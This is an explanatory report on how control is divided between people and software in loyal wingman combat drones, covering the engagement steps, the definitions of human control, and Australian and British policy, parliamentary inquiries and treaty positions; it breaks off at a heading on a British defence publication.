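# Autonomy and human control in Australian, European, Chinese and Russian loyal wingman drones

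## How control of a combat drone is divided between people and software

A loyal wingman, which air forces also call a collaborative combat aircraft, is an uncrewed combat aircraft that flies and fights alongside crewed ones. Older armed drones depend on a distant pilot. A ground crew flies the American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, over a satellite link. Onboard software flies a loyal wingman, while a person in a fighter, a command aircraft or a ground station gives it tasks. Australia's loyal wingman, the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, first flew on 27 February 2021 at the Woomera range in South Australia. A Boeing test pilot monitored it from a ground control station, according to Defense.info's *The Loyal Wingman and the Evolution of the Australian Approach to Airpower* (2021). The Australian Department of Defence (2021) described the project as a pathfinder for "smart human-machine teams". European states,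 China and Russia have also flown or shown similar aircraft.

The controller's orders can be narrow or broad. Balmuș and Stanciu (2026) describe "autonomous collaborative platforms", the wider family that includes loyal wingmen, as aircraft that carry out anything from specific commands to general objectives. A drone ordered to fly a given heading has little left to work out, while one ordered to keep enemy fighters away from a tanker has to choose its own route, position and timing. A drone's onboard autonomy consists of the decisions its own software makes without a new human order.

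### Why air forces want them

Each generation of fighters is more expensive than the last, so air forces buy fewer of them. The trade magazine Asia Pacific Defence Reporter presents loyal wingmen as a way to add "combat mass" to shrinking fleets and expose scarce pilots to less danger. An essay on The Forge, an Australian Defence website, cites a government review that found too few aircrew for high-tempo air combat. The essay also argues that aircraft would have to fly more than 1,500 kilometres to stop a Chinese H-6 bomber before it launches its cruise missiles at Australia, which is beyond the unrefuelled combat radius of Australia's crewed fighters.

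Taking the pilot out also lets a commander weigh the risk to the mission separately from the risk to a crew. According to the same essay, the Royal Air Force sorts such drones into three tiers: expendable ones that fly one or very few missions, "attritable" ones that should come back but whose loss is acceptable, and survivable ones whose loss would hurt. It is unclear how cheap the middle tier can be. *Beyond the buzzwords* (Joyce, 2025), a commentary by Keirin Joyce of the Australian Defence Force for the Australian air force's Air and Space Power Centre, put the Ghost Bat's type of engine at about US$1 million and the missiles it might carry at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more each.

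A drone sent where commanders would not send a pilot will often be far from its controller and within reach of enemy jamming. A pilot who looks after several drones while flying a fighter can give each one only moments of attention. Both are reasons to leave more of the control to software.

### The steps of an engagement

Suppose a loyal wingman is flying well ahead of a crewed fighter when an unknown aircraft approaches. Air forces divide what happens next into different steps, but nine are enough to show where work can pass between people and software.

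| Step | What a person could do | What the software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Point the radar or infrared sensor and watch the picture | Search an area alone and report what it detects |
| Identify | Judge from sensors, radio calls and intelligence whether the contact is hostile | Match the signal against a library of known aircraft and attach a label |
| Track | Keep a sensor on the contact by hand | Hold the contact, predict its path, merge readings from several aircraft |
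| Choose the target | Pick one contact out of several | Rank the contacts, recommend one, or pick one |
| Approve | Permit or refuse an attack on that contact | Wait for permission, or proceed unless someone objects |
| Move into position | Steer the drone, or order a heading and height | Plan and fly the approach |
| Release | Press the trigger at a chosen moment | Fire as soon as the conditions for a shot hold |
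| Guide | Send the missile corrections, or divert it if the weapon allows | Send corrections until the missile's own seeker takes over |
| Assess | Study the picture and decide whether to shoot again | Report a hit or a miss, and propose or start a second attack |

Release authority is the right to approve firing a weapon at a target. Firing parameters are the range, angle and other conditions that must be met before the weapon fires. A controller with release authority may approve an attack on a particular aircraft, then leave the software to fly the approach and fire once the parameters are met. The software then determines when and from where the drone fires. Between the approval and the shot, the target may turn for home or an airliner may come close to it, so it matters whether the controller can still withdraw the approval and whether it expires automatically.

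A controller's approval also depends on earlier steps, such as identifying the target. A controller who sees only a symbol that the software has marked hostile is accepting the software's identification, with little means of checking it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, identifies four "critical functions": acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives a broader account of military control that also includes gathering intelligence, analysing context, weighing civilian harm and deciding to attack. It raises the question of whether people are equally necessary at every stage.

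Changing one step in the sequence, while leaving the others as they are, could remove the need for a person to authorise an attack. In a 2011 doctrine note, quoted at length in the campaign group Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the British Ministry of Defence described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who then authorises the attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors.

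### In, on and out of the loop

These arrangements are usually described with three phrases, which the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch defined in *Losing Humanity* (2012). A human is in the loop when the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. DiNapoli still quotes this definition in *The End of the Loop* (2026). A human is on the loop when the weapon can do both by itself under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human is out of the loop when the weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

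If the controller does not respond, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, but one with a human on the loop does. The drone also receives no response when its radio link fails, so this difference matters most when the controller is least able to intervene.

Human Rights Watch classed some on-the-loop weapons as "fully autonomous", along with weapons that have nobody in the loop, because human oversight can be so limited that it hardly counts. The American defence department's term "autonomous weapon system", by contrast, covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, whether or not a person supervises it, according to Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) (2013).

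These phrases soon cause confusion when applied to a loyal wingman. Joyce classes the Ghost Bat as a "human-on-the-loop" system because a human mission commander directs the team while the drone flies and senses with a high degree of automation. Joyce adds that it cannot yet make lethal decisions independently. Under the Human Rights Watch definitions, a weapon that cannot attack without a person's approval has a human *in* the loop. The labels differ because Joyce's describes the flying, which a person supervises and can correct, while the Human Rights Watch label describes the attack, which a person must permit. A drone that flies itself but waits for approval to fire needs both labels, and even both do not fully describe a drone that chooses when to shoot once it has approval. DiNapoli grants that the loop is an appealing image but says it expresses the relation between people and automated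 processes "in a simplified way".

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) classifies weapons by what triggers the use of force, not by the operator's place in the loop. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention. A person activates the system, which then strikes when its sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. States still dispute the definition, but it covers mines, certain loitering munitions and the guns that defend ships against missiles. A weapon still meets the definition when an operator supervises it, and operators watch almost all such weapons in real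 time and can intervene.

The ICRC does not class a weapon as autonomous if its only autonomy lies in navigation or in "locking on" to pre-defined targets. A loyal wingman that plots its own route and then attacks the aircraft its controller picked is therefore not an autonomous weapon system in this sense. It would become one if the controller told it to attack any fighter of a certain type inside a certain area, because its sensors and a target profile would then determine which aircraft it struck. A person gives an order in both cases, and the ICRC insisted in the paper's original edition (2025) that a human always makes the decision to launch a weapon and carry out the attack, even when the weapon is autonomous. An official assurance that "a human decides" is therefore hard to assess without knowing whether that person decided to strike a particular aircraft or only to send the drone.

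### Levels of automation

Engineers also describe the division by degrees. At the lowest level of a typical scale, the person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests an action, acts if the person approves, acts unless the person objects in time, and finally acts alone. The middle levels are close to "in the loop" and "on the loop". But like those terms, a single scale gives one level to the whole machine, so it doesn't fit a drone that flies itself but needs a person's approval to fire.

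In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a separate level of automation for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each level can range from fully manual to fully automatic. In the engagement above, finding and tracking are acquisition, identifying is mostly analysis, choosing and approving are decision, and positioning, releasing and guiding are action. A loyal wingman that waits for approval might then be highly automated in acquisition, analysis and action, with little automation in decision.

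The model fits armed drones well, except that its "action" category covers both flying an approach and firing a missile. Few people would consider it equally serious to hand these two tasks to software, so a weapon needs a finer division than the model's four categories. Parasuraman and colleagues also held that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can require new coordination from the operator. They wanted designers to judge a level of automation first by its effect on human performance, then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. A pilot who no longer steers a drone still has to keep track of it, predict what it will do and notice when it is wrong.

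Joyce distinguishes instead between automated and autonomous systems, using definitions from the Australian Association for Uncrewed Systems, an industry body. An automated system follows scripted if-then rules, while an autonomous one can plan its own way to a goal in a complex environment. Joyce classes most of what flies today, "even impressive systems", as automated, and the Ghost Bat as semi-autonomous. Joyce places such aircraft at Level 4 of a scale on which a Level 5 machine determines its flight path, targets and attacks without human intervention, and does not expect a viable Level 5 combat aircraft before the 2040s.

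That distinction helps an air force buy software and know how far to trust it, but it is a poor guide to who controls a weapon. A missile with the simple rule "hit any radar that transmits on this frequency" is automated in Joyce's terms, since it follows a script. The ICRC's definition makes it an autonomous weapon system, however rudimentary the technology, because the rule and the sensor together select the target. Conversely, a drone with sophisticated navigation software, autonomous in Joyce's sense, falls outside the ICRC's category if a person picks each target. Official statements about "autonomy" can therefore contradict each other in wording while agreeing in substance, or the reverse.

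### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in the same paper that quoted the British doctrine note. It criticised the gap between two official positions. A defence minister had told Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control", but according to the doctrine note, an attack without human authorisation could be entirely legal if the system applied the law properly. Article 36 observed that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control alone excludes almost nothing. It asked the government to commit to meaningful human control *over individual attacks* and outlined what that would require in information, action and accountability. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) explained that meaningful control must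 be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly and became a major theme in May 2014, when delegations from 87 countries met in Geneva for the first discussion of autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. According to *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, five European states (Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Croatia) firmly supported a rule that people must control each attack. UNIDIR noted in 2014 that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what had to be controlled. Control over a weapon system might mean careful design and testing, with nobody supervising the attack itself. UNIDIR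 also raised a problem that applies to loyal wingmen, which is that autonomy is most attractive to armed forces when the enemy has cut or jammed the communications link, and it is unclear how anyone could exercise control then.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Governments publish very little of what they know about these aircraft. Their policy texts state what they intend and can commit them to rules that outsiders can hold them to, but these texts rarely cover a particular drone on a particular mission. Most of the documents that do are not public. Britain, for example, does not publish its legal reviews of new weapons and keeps its rules of engagement confidential, as the advocacy group Article 36 pointed out.

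A flight trial is better evidence of what a machine can do, because something did happen in the air, but it shows only one staged case. The organisers choose the target, clear the airspace and plan for a working link, and safety staff stand by to take over. The Ghost Bat's live firings are trials of this kind. They can show that a given sequence of orders works, but not that commanders would use the same sequence in a war with the link under attack.

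State media footage shows what a government wants rivals and its own public to see. Film of a drone beside a two-seat fighter does not show who was flying the drone, or whether anyone in the fighter could command it. The narration is still evidence of how officials want the controller's role to be understood, and changes in it over the years may be significant. Wartime losses are valuable evidence because nobody stages them, but wreckage and distant video show only the outcome, and the air force that knows why the drone stopped responding to commands has reasons to keep quiet.

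Simulator experiments measure human performance, such as how many drones a pilot can supervise before missing something. They can repeat the same situation with many pilots, which is impractical in flight trials. However, the pilots know that nobody will die, and the simulated drone behaves as its programmers expected a real one to behave. Legal and ethical analysis can set out the requirements that a division of control should meet, but it relies on the other sources for how control is actually divided.

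Evidence about software also goes out of date quickly. The essay on The Forge recommends keeping the software that flies the aircraft, which must pass slow airworthiness certification, separate from the mission software that handles tactics, so that engineers can update tactics quickly. It reports that the US Air Force has run separate competitions for the two. With that design, an air force could use a software update to move a step of the engagement from the controller to the drone without changing how the aircraft looks.

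## Australian policy: control as a chain of steps from design to use

Australian officials describe control as the combined effect of many decisions, most of which people make long before an attack. Australia has taken this approach instead of listing the decisions that must always stay with a person, as a government could do if it worried that software updates would move decisions from the controller to the drone.

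Australia set out its "system of control" in a 2019 working paper, *Australia's System of Control and applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, for the CCW's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's report on the group's March session, *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), Australia described a system that "incrementally builds upon itself", with controls at every stage of a weapon's design, development, training and use.

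The 2019 paper also had a diplomatic purpose. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2022) quotes a 2020 concept document from the Australian Defence Force. There, the force describes the 2019 paper and an earlier one on legal reviews as an attempt to show that existing international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, is enough to regulate current and envisaged weapons. If so, there is less need for a new treaty.

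### The nine stages

Lauren Sanders, a University of Queensland researcher and former Australian Army legal officer, uses a rifle to explain the idea in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, published on the law blog Opinio Juris in April 2024. The soldier who fires the rifle is the last of many people who control it. A government chose to buy it, testers confirmed that it performs as expected, officials checked that this performance meets legal standards, and commanders decided when soldiers may fire. The soldier must also know the rifle's limitations and how to use it.

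In the table below, the titles of the Australian paper's nine stages come from Devitt and Copeland. The other two columns are inferences from Sanders's description and ordinary military practice.

| Stage | Who would normally act | What they can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | Government and Parliament | What kinds of weapon Australia may acquire, and for what purposes |
| 2. Design and development | Manufacturers and Defence engineers | What the software can do, and what it will refuse to do |
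| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Test staff and Defence lawyers | Whether the weapon performs reliably and has lawful uses |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | The service that will own the weapon | Whether it enters service, and who may operate it |
| 5. Pre-deployment selection | Commanders and planners | Which weapons go on an operation |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | Commanders and specialist staff | Limits on how and where crews may use the weapon |
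| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | The units about to deploy | Whether people and equipment are ready for this operation |
| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Government, commanders and operators | Rules of engagement, targeting directives and particular attacks |
| 9. After-action evaluation | Commanders, analysts and lawyers | What went wrong, and which earlier stages need to change |

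Stage eight covers the whole engagement between a loyal wingman and an unknown aircraft, from finding the aircraft to assessing the damage. The other stages come before or after it, sometimes by many years.

Sanders reads the paper as reflecting the idea that an attack can be lawful without direct human control at the moment the weapon takes effect. With suitable design choices and limits on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. A loyal wingman ordered to attack any fighter of a certain type inside a certain area could therefore pass through all nine stages, as could one that waits for its controller to approve each target. An outsider who knows that Australia follows this system of control still cannot tell from that who holds release authority. That depends on the choices made within the stages, which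 the Ghost Bat's live firings illustrate for one case.

### The legal review of new weapons

The third stage includes a treaty obligation. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies to any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". (The campaign group Article 36 took its name from this provision.)

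Australia explained how it conducts legal reviews of weapons in its 2018 paper to the CCW expert group. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* reports that Defence, meaning the department and the armed forces together, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it reviews both new and "materially modified" weapons before acquiring and using them. Defence also said it would not deploy a weapon it could not use lawfully. Australia also promotes the practice abroad. *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025) says the country had hosted three annual expert workshops on legal reviews since 2023.

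Autonomy makes a review harder. Reviewers can judge a bullet fairly clearly by how often it hits its target in tests at a given distance. With an autonomous weapon, Sanders explains, they also have to ask whether the algorithm interprets sensor data well enough to recognise the objects it may strike, and whether the weapon can abort when something else comes within the radius of likely harm. Sanders regards deciding what standard is acceptable as a policy decision. Devitt and Copeland add that a thorough review must ensure that operators understand the weapon's functions, limitations and the likely consequences of using it.

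The words "materially modified" matter for loyal wingmen because a software update could let a drone fire without its controller's approval, and a review that concentrated on hardware could miss it. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, the research organisation RAND Australia told a later inquiry that the Australian Defence Force had added a "functional review" for emerging technologies, such as autonomous systems, to its guide to legal reviews. A functional review could catch such an update if Defence treats the update as a material change.

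Outsiders cannot easily check Article 36 reviews. The Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent public body, objected in *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry* (2024) that no mechanism enforces Article 36 and that states do not have to disclose the results of their reviews. The review also has a narrower purpose than its prominence in official statements might suggest. A favourable result means that the weapon has lawful uses, but somebody must still judge whether a particular attack is lawful at the time it is made.

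### The Defence policy settings on AI

When Sanders wrote in 2024, Australia had not yet announced its principles for responsible military AI. The Australian Department of Defence set them out in its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), released in March 2026. The policy applies to the armed forces and the department at every stage from research to decommissioning, and it imposes three obligations.

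Defence must comply with Australian and international law. It must also follow five values-based principles: individual accountability, attention to effects on people, explainability, reliability and security, and the reduction of unintended bias and harm. It must apply "proportionate controls", meaning testing, training, procedures and oversight that match the likely consequences of using the technology, including unintended ones.

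The most concrete rules concern accountability. Each AI capability must have an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for its current stage of life. When the capability moves from acquisition into service, for example, accountability passes to another official, and Defence must document the transfer. The outgoing officer must first record the technology's risks, limitations and controls and explain them to the successor. An Accountable Officer can delegate authority but remains accountable, and nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

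These officers are unlikely to be the people who direct a drone in combat. The department's examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, whose jobs concern acquiring and maintaining equipment. A pilot who approves a shot is still accountable, because the settings make all Defence officials accountable for their own contributions, but other people have the detailed documentation duties.

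The settings' short passage on weapon systems requires staff to seek legal advice as early as possible on whether, and at what stages, an Article 36 review is necessary. The passage does not require a person to approve each attack or forbid software to select a target, and the settings contain no specific rule on weapons release. The reliability principle calls for provisions against the risk of failure, presumably including a lost link, but the settings do not specify what an armed drone should do then.

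The Accountable Officer chooses how people control a system and must ensure that a suitable "control model" applies. The Australian Department of Defence's examples include human-machine teaming and teaming between machines. It groups "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" together as direct oversight and supervision, although only the first makes a drone hold its fire if the controller does not respond. An officer could choose either and comply with the settings, as long as the choice suited the system's purpose, capabilities and limitations. Rules of engagement could still require human approval on a given operation, but armed forces rarely publish them.

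### What parliamentary committees concluded

In 2015 an Australian Senate committee studying unmanned platforms was "not convinced" that the law of war and existing arms control agreements should be the only rules for autonomous weapons. Devitt and Copeland recount that it recommended the government support international efforts to establish a regulatory regime.

A subcommittee heard evidence on this question in March 2024, during an inquiry into Defence's 2022–23 annual report. The Human Rights Commission had told it that software could arguably never apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The commission wanted an "informed human in the loop" who could scrutinise what the machine proposes, and a ban on lethal technology that cannot work that way. It also feared a "responsibility vacuum"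 in which nobody answers for an unlawful strike. Professor Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland replied that the existing rules can in principle deal with new technologies, although some may need fresh interpretation. He conceded that autonomy could make it hard to find an individual with criminal intent, but argued that the state that used the weapon would still be responsible.

According to the Parliament of Australia's chapter on the inquiry, the subcommittee was persuaded that humanitarian law, and Article 36 in particular, is adequate for regulating autonomous weapons. It also accepted Liivoja's point about state responsibility. It strongly urged Defence to keep meeting its Article 36 obligations, to test systems before they enter service and to train people to understand their limits. It made no formal recommendation on autonomous weapons in that chapter. State responsibility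 gives victims' governments a state to hold to account, but it doesn't identify a person who could have stopped the attack.

The subcommittee's terms also make the finding less clear. It described "autonomous weapon systems" as generally requiring a human in or on the loop, and used "lethal" autonomous weapon systems for those that select and attack targets independently. The broader term therefore includes weapons that the ICRC would not call autonomous.

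A later inquiry, which held hearings in November 2025, dealt with the Ghost Bat directly. Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan of the Royal Australian Air Force called the aircraft semi-autonomous and said that "we always have a person in control of it", from a ground station or another aircraft. His quoted evidence concerns control of the aircraft and does not cover weapons release. According to the Parliament of Australia's account, the committee acknowledged that it had received "limited evidence" on how Defence ensures compliance with international policy, but said it was satisfied that the armed forces comply. In Recommendation 19, it asked the government to ensure that regulation of Defence's use of autonomous systems is "fit for purpose" and has due regard for humanitarian law.

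Defence responded to such concerns in its evidence by saying that existing law covers autonomous weapons, that all weapons undergo legal review, and that a "system of controls" manages the remaining risks. The policy settings add named officers and documented transfers, but no rule about attacks. The committee's phrase "fit for purpose" is loose enough that the government could claim to have satisfied the recommendation without one. As for the Senate committee's 2015 advice, Australia has taken part in the international talks while resisting a binding instrument.

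### Whether earlier steps can replace control over the attack

A loyal wingman might pass its tests and legal review, deploy under careful rules, and then meet a situation nobody foresaw, such as an airliner far off its route. If no person has to approve the shot, nobody with current knowledge of the scene weighs the danger. The campaign group Article 36 asked in 2013 for control over individual attacks because general assurances about human control did not rule this out.

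According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the Dutch chair of the CCW expert group, Robert in den Bosch, asked at a 2025 consultation whether humanitarian law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people may sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly beforehand. The earlier stages in Australia's chain of control can replace control over the attack only if the law allows indirect control.

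Sanders thinks the answer depends on the legal rule. Some rules may depend so heavily on context that a person has to apply them in real time, with or without help from software, and states have to decide which ones. Proportionality is a hard case because the military value of a strike changes with the time, the place and the rest of the battle. Under the system of control, designers or commanders could bar a weapon in advance from any strike where it cannot assess these factors adequately. For example, a drone might be allowed to fire only over a stretch of sea closed to civilian traffic. How well such a limit works depends on how accurately they predict where the difficult cases will arise, and it has to hold even when the drone's picture of its surroundings is wrong.

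Sanders also worries about how armed forces might adopt the approach. Because it largely describes what a modern military already does when it buys and uses weapons, it is easy to follow, but it is also easy to adopt in a "facile way", with no extra resources or attention for the problems that autonomy creates. A second worry is that when many people control a weapon, each may assume that legal compliance is somebody else's problem. Accountable Officers partly address this, since each stage now has a named official. Sanders also asked for measurable standards at each stage. The policy settings do not provide them, but Sanders considers the system "a useful scaffold" for such standards.

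Campaigners want faster action. SafeGround, an Australian member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, argued before the CCW's 2021 review conference, in *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy*, that Australia has an ethical obligation to support a binding instrument. It would prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot use with meaningful control, and regulate other autonomous weapons. SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) contends that Defence's work on AI ethics misses the central problem and calls on Australia to rule out fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, makes a similar demand of all states and warns that these weapons erode accountability for unlawful killings.

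Australia has a reasonable case for looking beyond the moment of firing. A controller's approval is worth little if the software has misidentified the target, so the people who designed and tested that software also exercise some control. Control at these earlier stages is therefore necessary, but it may not be sufficient, and the critics' case depends on that distinction.

### Australia's reply and its position on a treaty

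Australia has argued in Geneva against calls for a ban. In *LAWS GGE 13-17 November 2017* (2017), the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva described a sweeping prohibition as premature and gave particular weight to Article 36 reviews. The following year, in *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, the mission pointed out that states had no agreed definition of the weapons and argued that systems outside human control have no military utility. Commanders do have reason to reject a weapon they can't direct, but the campaigners also object to weapons that people control only in advance, and those can be very useful, especially when the enemy is jamming the link.

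In 2019 Australia said no specific ban was needed "at this time" if states upheld their existing obligations. Defence adds that autonomous weapons could save lives and reduce the risk to its own personnel. SafeGround in effect replies that there should be a rule against certain weapons before armed forces come to depend on them.

Australia's most explicit recent statement on a treaty is its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. According to a summary by Stop Killer Robots (2024), Australia did not currently support negotiating a legally binding instrument, nor did it support a parallel process outside the CCW. The government still referred readers to that submission in August 2025, when it gave the UN its views on other military uses of AI. A working paper that November was more constructive in tone but did not commit Australia to a treaty. In it, the Australian Government (2025) condemned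 "obstructionist tactics" in the CCW, called the convention equipped to address new weapons technologies and promised to do its utmost for a successful outcome in the expert group.

The journalist Sian Powell reported in *Australia invests billions in AI 'killer drones' while resisting global ban* (2026) that Australia was still refining its official position. In November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without settling whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so Australia cannot have blocked that decision, but it could accept the mandate without giving up its reservations about a binding treaty.

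## British policy: human involvement that depends on context

Britain, like Australia, describes human control over a weapon as extending throughout its life, and argued for this view in working papers to the CCW expert group in 2018 and 2020. Unlike Australia's policy settings, British policy also has a rule specifically for weapons that choose their own targets. The rule requires people to be involved but does not specify when they must act or what they must decide.

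### The 2022 rule and two ways to meet it

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence's policy statement on military AI, does not rule out AI in weapons but insists on "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. Its two examples of such involvement are "some form of real-time human supervision" and "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters", which means limits that people fix beforehand, such as where the weapon may operate, for how long and against what.

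A supervisor can stop an attack that is going wrong. When control relies on limits set in advance, nobody has to be watching, and the last human decision may come before the target has even appeared. The ministry argued that people can exercise "satisfactory and rigorous" control without always supervising in real time, and that requiring supervision could needlessly hamper a weapon. It gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to open fire faster than a person could react. The example is persuasive but easy, because very few civilian objects fly at a warship at several times the speed of sound. Targets are harder to identify for a loyal wingman looking for enemy fighters, though it usually has more time.

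In the same statement, the ministry called teams of people and machines its default approach, said that "more autonomous" does not necessarily mean "more capable", and promised to decide the degree of autonomy case by case.

An annex on lethal autonomous weapons calls weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement "not acceptable". It then states that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". The annex doesn't define "fully autonomous" separately, but read with the main text, the term seems to cover only weapons that lack adequate human involvement of either kind. On that reading, a drone that picks its own targets within limits set by people would not be "fully autonomous" in the British sense, although it would be an autonomous weapon system under the ICRC's definition.

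In their first reaction, Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign called it significant that the government recognised a line machines should not cross, but complained of a lack of detail. In September 2022 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the ministry planned to elaborate on the phrase, so that officers would have guidance on which weapons and uses were acceptable (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022).

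### How "always under human control" gave way

Earlier British promises about human control were simpler. In the 2010s BAE Systems built Taranis, a stealthy uncrewed combat aircraft that flew as a technology demonstrator and never entered service. According to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, the ministry said that if such aircraft entered service, trained military crews on the ground would control them at all times. BAE likewise presented the project as a test of whether an uncrewed aircraft could carry out strikes under a human operator's control. Taranis was unarmed, so its flights could not show how a crew would authorise a real attack.

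The 2013 assurance to Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control", which Article 36 criticised, was already looser than the promise about ground crews, because almost any weapon is under human control in some sense. An outsider can at least ask whether a crew is at the controls.

In 2017, British military doctrine added to the confusion by reserving the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand higher-level intent, which no weapon then could. The following year, a House of Lords committee on AI urged the government to align its definition with other countries'. According to Airforce Technology, the committee feared that Britain would otherwise end up "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory".

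Britain was using its present wording by November 2021. Computer Weekly's *Minister refuses to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons* reports that the defence minister Baroness Goldie told the Lords that British forces "do not use lethal force without context-appropriate human involvement". Lord Coaker, for the opposition, asked whether she could say unequivocally that humans would always be involved. She answered that human *responsibility* for using a system could not be removed. This did not answer the question, because a commander can be responsible for an attack that nobody watched.

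In the Commons in June 2023, the former cabinet minister Theresa Villiers asked the defence minister James Cartlidge to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control and never operate autonomously, as reported in Anews' *UK minister* (2023). Cartlidge instead promised "context-appropriate human involvement". Ministers had moved from promising that a person would be in control at every moment to promising that people would be involved to a suitable extent. The newer wording is arguably more candid about weapons that already find their own targets, but it gives Parliament less to hold a minister to.

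### The Lords committee and the government's refusal to define

In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a cross-party committee on AI in weapon systems. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that gave evidence. The committee's report, also called *Proceed with Caution*, came out on 1 December 2023 and concluded that the government's promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" had "not lived up to reality". UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* adds that the committee wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions about autonomous weapons.

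The committee and the UK Government disagreed most sharply over definitions. The committee proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. Weapons with varying degrees of autonomy in these functions would be "partially" autonomous. In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), the government refused to adopt any official definition.

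The government gave two main reasons. First, people in the debate on autonomous weapons tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, and the government thought such a treaty would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. Second, the committee's definitions describe what a system could do at one point in its life and leave out the controls that people apply at other points. A ban based on them could therefore cover a system that has the potential to act autonomously but is prevented from doing so in practice.

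The second reason fits loyal wingmen fairly well. An aircraft might be able to attack on its own while its settings and orders make it wait for approval every time, and a definition based on capability would treat it as a fully autonomous weapon. But this supports a better definition, such as one that covers how forces configure and use a weapon. Without any definition, the pledge not to develop "fully autonomous weapon systems" depends on how the government interprets those words at the time.

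The committee also wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, and said this mattered particularly when weapons select and attack targets. The UK Government accepted the first point. It said that "context" includes the weapon's purpose, its surroundings, the threat and the risks of its behaviour, so a battle at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment. It defined "human involvement" as authorised and qualified people using their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" what the system does. Before use, this includes testing, risk management and operator training; during use, targeting procedures, parameters and monitoring; and afterwards, investigations and software updates.

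By that account, an engineer who restricts the software and an officer who sets the boundary of the operating area are both involved in a later attack, and both do influence its result. However, the response does not specify any one of these steps as required for every attack. The committee's emphasis on selecting and attacking targets suggested such a requirement.

The government was more accommodating on training, agreeing that operators need enough technical knowledge to have the confidence and capacity to override a weapon, though not as much as a software engineer. It also said that a weapon would need another legal review if an update materially changed it. On a treaty, it maintained that existing humanitarian law was an effective framework and that the CCW group was the right forum.

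The committee had also asked that the ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts and officials, examine autonomous weapons. The government replied that the panel's terms of reference already covered the subject. But according to the 2022 statement, the panel had no part in creating the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

Lord Lisvane, the committee's chair, opened a debate on the report in April 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Friday 19th April 2024*, 2024). Computer Weekly reported that some speakers wanted much more caution, while others wanted fewer restraints so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries.

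### What Joint Service Publication 936 adds

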